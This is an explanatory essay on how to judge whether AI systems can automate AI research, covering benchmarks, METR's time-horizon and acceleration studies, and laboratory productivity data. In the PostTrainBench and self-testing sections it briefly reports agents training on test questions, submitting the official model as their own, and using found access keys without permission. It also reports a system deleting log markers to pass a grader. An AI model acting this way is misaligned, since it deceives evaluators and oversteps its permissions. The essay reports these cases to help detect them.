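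In one run, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to complete short computer programs. The agent first tried the base model on 20 problems, and the model solved none. It then searched the web for training data and wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test problems. The first round of training, on about 203,000 examples, hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and tried again. The training finished, but the evaluation crashed because a file was missing. The agent identified and downloaded the file, then measured a score of 28.7%. A final round of training raised this to 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's model.

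The agent chose a method, recovered from a bad decision and fixed an unexpected fault. A good engineer would probably have estimated the length of the first run before starting it.

Opus 4.6 had the best overall score in March 2026, at 23.2%. The companies' own post-trained versions of the same models scored 51.1%. The results by benchmark, in percent, are more informative:

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model shown examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
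|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

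The agent roughly tripled the base models' average. But base models often fail because they don't answer in the required form. On the science questions they score 8.5%, when guessing would give 25%. Showing a base model a few worked examples in its instructions fixes much of this without any training and raises the average to 18.1%. The agent beat that method by about five points, all of them from function calling, in which a model has to write a correctly formatted request to another program. On the other six benchmarks, ten hours of training did about as well as the examples, or worse.

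Agents did beat the companies in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Official post-training uses thousands of chip-hours, but it has to make a model good at conversation, reasoning, many languages and safety, while the agent had a single target. A fairer comparison would give a human engineer the same target, chip and ten-hour limit.

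The harness, the software around the agent, also made a large difference. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's harness and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one. A low score may therefore be due to a poor harness.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading the finished official model instead of training one. Some found access keys for other AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. An agent that submits the official model would match the experts' score without training anything, so a judge has to inspect what the agent did as well as its result.

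Scores have risen since. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for three of the four base models. On Qwen3-4B, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average from 4.5% to 36.5%, closing nearly four-fifths of the gap to the official version's 44.8%. The 36.5% isn't directly comparable with March's 23.2%, which is an average across four base models. The pattern of strengths is similar, though. The agent's version scored higher than the official one on function calling (93.5% to 84%) but far lower on creative writing (13.6% to 49.2%), which has no correct answer to check against.

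Other researchers have built on the benchmark. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that help agents by organising the search for data or by dividing the work into explicit stages. RSI-Dojo generates large numbers of post-training exercises so that researchers can collect agents' attempts and train a model on them, which builds the skill into the model's weights. This could be a step towards a successor that is better at building successors, or it could produce models that are good only at exercises resembling PostTrainBench. Testing the trained agents on a different kind of training problem would help to show which.

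Tests of pretraining use very small models. In a NanoGPT speedrun, contestants change the program that trains a small language model so that the model reaches a set quality sooner. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5.2 a version of this task before Anthropic released the model. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, largely because of its strong result on this task. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. Anthropic reviewed METR's text and could suggest changes, and METR approved the final version.

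A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Good small-scale results show that an AI can find improvements, but the judge also needs to know whether the AI can predict which of them will work at full size.

In PostTrainBench, the agent chooses among mostly familiar methods, but Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher, from April 2026, had to find new ones. The weak-to-strong problem is how to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people supervise AI that knows more than they do. Researchers score a method by how much of the gap between the two models it recovers. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 80% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the weak model's answers. The method has then recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.75.

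Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI has autonomously produced better solutions than human experts to the weak-to-strong problem in AI safety research. For the successor definition, that counts for more than following a known method well. However, people chose the problem, and a computer can score the solutions. An AI could also find a method that exploits a peculiarity of one dataset, so the judge should test the winning method on new data and larger models before giving it credit.

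### Finding capability gaps

An agent in PostTrainBench knows what to improve because the researchers tell it which benchmark to target. To test whether AI can find gaps, a judge would withhold that information. The AI would get a model, its results and its transcripts, and would have to identify what was wrong, the likely cause and an experiment that would show whether the diagnosis was right. The judge would then run the experiments and compare the AI's choices with those of experienced researchers.

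One part of this is predicting which ideas will work. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for the same task, along with the results. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 of these pairs and let it look up related papers. The test pairs came from papers published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended, so the model couldn't simply remember the answers.

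The system picked the better idea in 77% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On a set about language processing, it scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for human experts. Standard models without the special training did no better than chance.

These results suggest that a model can learn part of research judgement from records of past experiments, and that experts are worse at it than most people would expect. But researchers discard bad ideas before publishing, and a laboratory has to judge those too. On unpublished ideas the system's accuracy fell to 63.6%. It also chose between two options that people had written down, which is easier than coming up with a new one. Chan and colleagues say cautiously that AI is now better than experts "in some situations" at predicting both which ideas will succeed and which next steps are worth taking.

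In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, an update to its capability tests. In one task, which was closer to the actual job, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. A good evaluation reveals something that models can't do and that existing tests miss, so the task comes very close to testing whether models can find capability gaps. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

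Even so, models have improved at this task. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it can't say much about how fast models are improving at them.

Whole research papers could also provide evidence. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, which Nature published in 2026, describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes up the results. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored highly enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as planned.

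This shows that AI can go through all the stages without a person doing any of them. It's weaker evidence of judgement, because people selected the three papers from a larger number and workshops accept work that the main conference would reject. Reviewers also assess whether a paper is sound and interesting, not whether a laboratory should spend its computing power on the idea, and a good paper may be of no use to anyone building the next model.

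The most likely cause of a false pass here is that people pick out the AI's best answers. Suppose an AI lists 100 weaknesses in a model, and a senior researcher recognises two of them as important. The AI will seem to have discovered them, although the researcher did the difficult part. A judge should have the AI rank its own list, then test the top few, including any that look foolish. It also helps to check whether the AI favours weaknesses that are easy to measure.

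The companies still leave this work largely to their staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AI might be capable of more than OpenAI lets it do, but METR's results suggest that this division of work also reflects a limitation of the AI.

### Testing its own work

A judge can plant errors in an AI's work and count how many the AI finds. The judge should also count false alarms. Accuracy alone can be misleading, because if 20 out of 100 experiments contain a mistake, an AI that approves everything is right 80% of the time without finding any of them.

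Agents are fairly good at some routine checks. OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time at checking on training runs, which is the figure in Udinmwen's title. Agents are less reliable when the cause of a problem is unclear. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

The Opus 4.5 run shows both good testing and its limits. The agent removed likely test problems from its training data, which many people forget to do, and measured its model before and after each change. But the improvement from 28.7% to 37.3% on 150 problems is 13 more correct answers, which could easily be partly luck. The first check used only 20 problems, so each one was worth five percentage points. An agent that makes dozens of decisions from such small samples will keep some changes that do nothing.

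A more serious problem is that the test itself may be flawed. If a program grades the work, an AI can pass without doing what the program's author wanted, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it deleted the log markers. Adding more AI reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In Google DeepMind's simulation of a mathematics conference, agents won credit from other agents for proofs that didn't establish any result, so such credit is poor evidence that an AI has done any mathematics.

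Computer-checked proofs don't settle the matter, because a proof checker verifies every step but only for the statement it receives. Someone could give it a flawless proof of a trivial statement under a title that describes a much stronger result. In AI research, the equivalent is a real improvement on a benchmark that doesn't measure the intended ability.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how much human work goes into guarding against such problems. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating in agents' runs. Several people then review each suspicious run and correct its score where necessary. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it, since code can pass every test and still be unfit to use.

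Some work has no automatic test. METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people. A researcher judging an argument for a new training method has a similar task, because the experiment that would settle it may be months away.

To avoid a false pass, the judge should use a final test that the AI has never seen and can't alter. The AI should first predict its score on that test. If it expects 70% and gets 40%, it can't assess its own work, even if the work is good.

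### Reliability over a chain of steps

Building a model takes many steps, and a mistake in one can ruin the rest. If all *n* steps have to succeed, and each succeeds with the same probability *p* regardless of the others, the chance of completing the model is *pⁿ*.

| Success rate per step | Ten steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | practically 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
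| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An AI could pass separate tests of all four abilities and still be unable to build a successor. An 80% success rate would be excellent on most benchmarks, but an AI with that success rate at each step has only an 11% chance of completing ten steps in a row.

The calculation underestimates an agent that notices its mistakes. If an agent that succeeds at 80% of steps detects three-quarters of its failures and retries each of those once, its success rate per step rises to 92% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.8), and its chance of completing ten steps rises from 11% to 43%. Self-testing makes the other three abilities far more useful. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on the length of tasks that AI can do, attributes recent gains mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

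METR calls its measure the time horizon. For each task, it estimates how long a human expert would need, usually by paying skilled people to do it and averaging the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon at 50% means the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the agent itself usually needs much less time.

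Horizons are much shorter at the 80% level than at 50%. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. At 80% it was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were about 14.5 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%. METR corrected an error in its method in March, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50% figure at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

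The chain calculation doesn't fit these figures. If an agent ran the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, and for Opus 4.6 more than four and a half hours on the first estimate. The measured 80% horizons are much shorter, probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group.

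By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's tests to measure well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite it introduced in January (METR, 2026) take a person eight hours or more, so METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, though the human completion times for these are mostly estimates. Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

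ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time of AI time horizons changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less stable, because a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

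METR's tasks are also tidier than most research, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the human times were new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for work that the companies' staff give to AI. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

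Naam's comparison depends on that extrapolation, and some of the tasks that staff set may have been impossible, which would make the real horizons look too short. But such errors would have to be very large to account for a gap of more than thirtyfold. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar weakness when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. For judging whether an AI meets the successor definition, the 80% horizon on a laboratory's own tasks is more useful than the 50% horizon on METR's, because the laboratory's tasks include the unclear instructions and half-finished code that an AI would have to deal with if the researchers left.

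## Measuring how much AI speeds up research inside laboratories

Tests on set tasks can show what an AI is able to do, but not how much difference it makes to a laboratory that uses it every day. For that, a judge needs figures from inside the companies. They report three different things:

- how much of the work AI does
- how much faster people work when they have AI
- how much faster the company's models improve

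AI can write more of a laboratory's code and speed up its projects without making its models improve faster. Suppose AI writes 95% of the code and researchers finish projects four times as fast. If most of the extra projects are minor, or if they all have to wait for the same chips, the next model may be no better than it would have been without AI. Only the pace at which models improve bears directly on the successor definition, because a successor has to be a better model. The share of code written by AI and the speed of projects can help explain a change in that pace, but they can't show that it has changed.

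### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

Anthropic counted the lines of code it could trace to Claude. It considers the count conservative, because the tracing has gaps and some of the other lines come from programs that generate code automatically. The company's leaders have also said that Claude writes 90% or more of the code, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* found that the choice of which code to count mattered even more in earlier figures. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the merged lines, but probably closer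 to 90% of all code that was at all useful.

OpenAI has used a different unit, the agent workday. In September 2026 it reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, so agents accounted for about 76% of the combined total. The meaning of that figure depends on what counts as an agent workday. If it measures running time, it includes hours when the agent made no progress. If it measures work that would take a person a day, someone has to estimate how long the person would take. Failed attempts matter because OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

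OpenAI had also set September 2026 as the date for an AI "research intern". An intern mostly does work that someone more experienced has chosen, so an AI could reach this milestone and still fall well short of the successor definition.

In Anthropic's data, Claude succeeded without correction on the most open-ended coding tasks 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions, and it may have missed the kinds of mistake that Claude tends to make. In one of the harder tasks, Claude took about two hours to find the obscure setting that was causing a routine upgrade to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. The work would normally have taken two or three days.

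Claude is weaker at choosing goals. To measure its judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unproductive direction. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose Opus 4.5 51% of the time and the later Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

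These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If both results held in general, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher more than half the time only if the researcher chose badly in over two-thirds of all decisions.

Claude did far better when people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. On the weak-to-strong problem, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the models in a week. Claude agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, although their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic concluded "We are not there yet" about an AI that could autonomously design and develop its own successor.

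### How much faster people work

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code and not only suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when agents could work alone for longer.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the code also does jobs that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. Nobody had been planning to do that work, so the company gained the value of the fixes but didn't save four years of an engineer's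 time.

Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have done anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

There is good reason to distrust such estimates. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found its staff survey to be poor evidence because of the sample size, the framing and the level of detail of the questions. METR's own research had also shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. Respondents may also confuse speed with value. In a survey the same month, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster people finished tasks and how much more work they produced that their team or its leaders would find valuable.

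Experiments avoid some of these problems but have become harder to run. METR asks developers to list tasks they plan to do, then allows AI on some and forbids it on others. In a February update, METR (2026) quoted developers who said that dread of working without AI affected which tasks they submitted. If people hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment will underestimate AI's effect. METR suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, in which people might be more willing to follow the rules.

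By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were giving much higher estimates. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal emoji polls on Slack, the workplace chat service, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

### Amdahl's law

Even if every researcher worked 12 times as fast, the laboratory as a whole might not. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go.

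Suppose a project takes one unit of time without AI. A fraction *p* of that time goes on tasks that AI can speed up, and AI makes those tasks *s* times as fast. They now take *p*/*s*. The other tasks still take 1 − *p*. The new total is the sum of the two, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its original time, so the speed-up is 1 / 0.19, or about 5.3. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the other 10% of the work would still take 0.1 of the original time, so the speed-up could not exceed 10.

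| Share of original time that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI can't do half of the work, making it ten times better helps little, and extending it to more of the work helps much more.

Anthropic's 80% is a share of lines of code, while *p* is a share of the time that the whole project used to take, so a judge can't put the 80% into the formula as *p*. If writing code took 40% of the time and AI made it eight times faster, the whole project would be only about 1.5 times faster.

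The tasks that AI doesn't speed up also take up a larger share of people's time. In the example with a speed-up of 5.3, their share rises from 10% to 53% (0.1 / 0.19). This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became a bottleneck when engineers began to produce far more code. The company now has Claude review every proposed change as well, and found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website before they reached users.

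The law assumes that people keep doing the same project in the same way. In practice, they change what they attempt when AI reduces the work involved. One Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments were never run when coding up an idea took a day or two, and that colleagues tried far more ideas once they had AI. So the law can't replace a measurement of how quickly the models are improving.

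### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR measured how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Its team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, worked inside the company for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

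The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal records on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models against time and compared the slope after October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025. It dated unreleased models by the day most employees could first use them.

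Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period as in the earlier one. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

Including the newer, unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump, at Mythos, with no change in the rate otherwise. The internal models make that harder to believe.

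The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other choices in the analysis matter as much. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumed task difficulty was distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

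METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

If models are improving at 2.0 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one, roughly 40% below Anthropic's present pace. The removal test also requires an estimate of how much Anthropic would slow down without its researchers, which METR does not give. But Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's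 AI therefore probably did not meet the successor definition in October 2026.

AI may have crossed Anthropic's own, lower threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

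By early November, Anthropic had written in its S-1, which a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

METR's choice of baseline counts against that conclusion. The threshold requires twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, but METR compared the present with a period that may have been slow for Anthropic. A faster baseline would lower the ratio.

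According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its judgement, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could list what it had seen but not describe it. The list includes intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

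Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

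When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, added a more specific explanation in response to METR's findings. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which reinforcement learning trains to work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company has had one doubling, so perhaps both had the same cause and it simply reached Anthropic later.

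METR partly agrees, since it also gives causes other than AI a large role in late 2025. It disagrees about what keeps the pace high now, but its reasons for crediting AI are redacted. Future scores may help settle the question. If Anthropic only caught up in reinforcement learning, its rate should hold steady, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If better AI is speeding up research, the rate should keep rising as the AI improves, unless something else holds it back.

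*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers a larger training run a likely factor in the size of the jump at Mythos. It also quotes Anthropic as saying that it interviewed the people involved, and that they confirmed the advances were made without significant help from the AI models of the time. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change in rate, but not against a jump combined with a faster rate. Two of the unreleased models also seem to be different versions of models already on the graph, so they add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

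A second METR study, published on November 24, met the same objection. It analyzed a recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that public information explains most of the acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power would produce such a jump. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but says METR should have included it among the possible explanations.

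### Computing power for experiments

An idea for improving a model is worth little until someone tests it, and testing requires chips. If a laboratory sets aside 10,000 chips for experiments and each experiment needs 100 of them for a week, it can run 100 experiments a week. If AI agents raise the number of promising ideas from 100 a week to 1,000, the laboratory can still test only 100. AI can then speed up progress only by choosing better experiments or making each one use less computing time. The agents also need chips, which may leave fewer for experiments.

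This may be why a company's models improve only twice as fast even though its researchers feel 12 times as fast. Cotra explains the difference with a simple model, shown here with the figures from Anthropic's example of a normal year.

1. Doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a ninefold one. Computing power still only triples, so algorithms have to improve 27-fold. That is three triplings in a year instead of one, so progress in algorithms must be three times as fast.
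2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that output is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power. With computing power for experiments growing as before, tripling the output takes 3², or nine, times as much labour.

Cotra estimates that the labour speed-up is four to nine times, a range that reflects uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. Her estimate rises to about ten times when she accounts for the easiest improvements having already been made. That is close to what the staff report about themselves, but the agreement depends heavily on how labour and computing power are weighted. If labour counted for 30% and computing power for 70%, the labour speed-up would have to be about 39 times.

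Amdahl's law can fit the same two numbers. If people are 12 times as fast and the whole process is twice as fast, *p* is about 55%, and the other 45% of the original time went on things that AI hasn't sped up, such as waiting for experiments to finish. But the two models give very different results if AI makes researchers 100 times as fast. The overall speed-up would be only about 2.2 under Amdahl's law. In Cotra's model, leaving aside the growing difficulty of finding improvements, progress in algorithms would be ten times as fast and overall progress 5.5 times as fast.

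In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's finding rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, in which progress can go no faster than its slowest-growing input, because labour accelerated and progress roughly doubled even though computing power did not accelerate. This reasoning depends on AI having caused the doubling. Davidson still finds it plausible that computing power will become the limit somewhat later, especially if some of the best algorithms only work, or only show their value, in larger models.

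Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

A laboratory could test the question directly. It would take a large number of similar research projects and assign them at random to four groups, giving some twice as many agents, some twice the computing power for experiments, and some both. After several months it would measure how much each group had improved a model that none of them had used for practice. Here are invented results for a laboratory short of computing power:

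| | Usual computing power | Twice the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Usual number of agents | 100 | 190 |
| Twice the agents | 105 | 200 |

Doubling the agents raises progress from 100 to only 105, while doubling the computing power raises it to 190. In a laboratory short of labour, these results would be reversed. The groups would have to keep their discoveries to themselves until the experiment ended, which would put a company at a disadvantage in a race. The experiment would also have to include some large training runs, because an improvement to a small model may not carry over to a large one.

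The laboratory's existing records are an easier way to check what limits research. Computing power is the limit if approved experiments wait days for chips, and labour is the limit if chips sit idle while people or agents decide what to run next.

### What an outside judge would need to see

Anyone can track released models. Epoch AI, for example, looks for acceleration in four measures, including its own index, METR's time horizon and a combined score on mathematics tests. But a company may already be using a better, unreleased model to build the next one, and outsiders cannot check its figures for merged code, staff productivity or chip use.

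Evaluators who test a model before its release see a little more. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten working days of access to the model. As with Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could edit METR's summary before publication. METR could form a preliminary view of what the model could do, but could not measure how much the model had changed the work at Anthropic.

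To judge whether AI has taken over the building of successors, an outsider would need:

1. **Scores over several generations.** These should include unreleased models, with the dates when staff could first use them, on tests that the best models haven't nearly mastered. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching that point.
2. **Other inputs over the same period.** The judge needs the number of researchers and the computing power for training and for experiments, to see how much of the acceleration they could explain.
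3. **The history of individual improvements.** For a random sample of the changes that made the new model better, the records should show who proposed each one, who carried it out and who decided to keep it.
4. **An experiment.** The laboratory would withhold its AI from some projects at random, or give some of them extra computing power, and report all the results.
5. **Researchers' time.** A record of what people spend their days on would show which tasks they still do and whether the number of those tasks is shrinking.

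Chan and colleagues address some of the same topics in a separate 2026 paper on measuring the automation of AI research. They propose tracking how researchers divide their time and how much research spending goes to capital, such as chips, rather than to people. They also suggest recording incidents in which AI subverts the controls on it.

METR saw much of the evidence in the first two items but could publish little of it. Midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The check would have helped show whether more chips were going to capabilities research, which could have caused some of the acceleration but would not show up in figures for total computing power.

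Companies could disclose more without giving away their methods. Anthropic could set its research computing power in 2024 at 100 and publish each later year's figure relative to that, which would show the trend without revealing the actual amount. It could also let a second group of evaluators see the redacted evidence and state publicly whether they agree with METR. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full assessment, by subpoena if necessary.

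Evaluators who depend on a company's permission have some reason to soften their criticism of it. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

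## What crossing the threshold would and would not show

Suppose outsiders got all the evidence they asked for, and it showed that a laboratory's AI could build a better successor without the laboratory's researchers. That result alone would not establish that the AI was generally intelligent or that progress was about to speed up sharply, though many people would conclude both. Whether the AI is general depends on how far skill at AI research carries over to other work, and whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

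### A system that can build AI and little else

AI research is unusually well suited to automation by AI because it happens almost entirely on computers and researchers can often measure whether a change helped. Chan and colleagues give these as reasons to expect companies to automate it before most other work. But the same features make it unrepresentative of human work. A system might run an AI training programme very well and still be unable to calm an angry customer, or to notice after three months at a firm that the finance director never reads past the first page of a memo.

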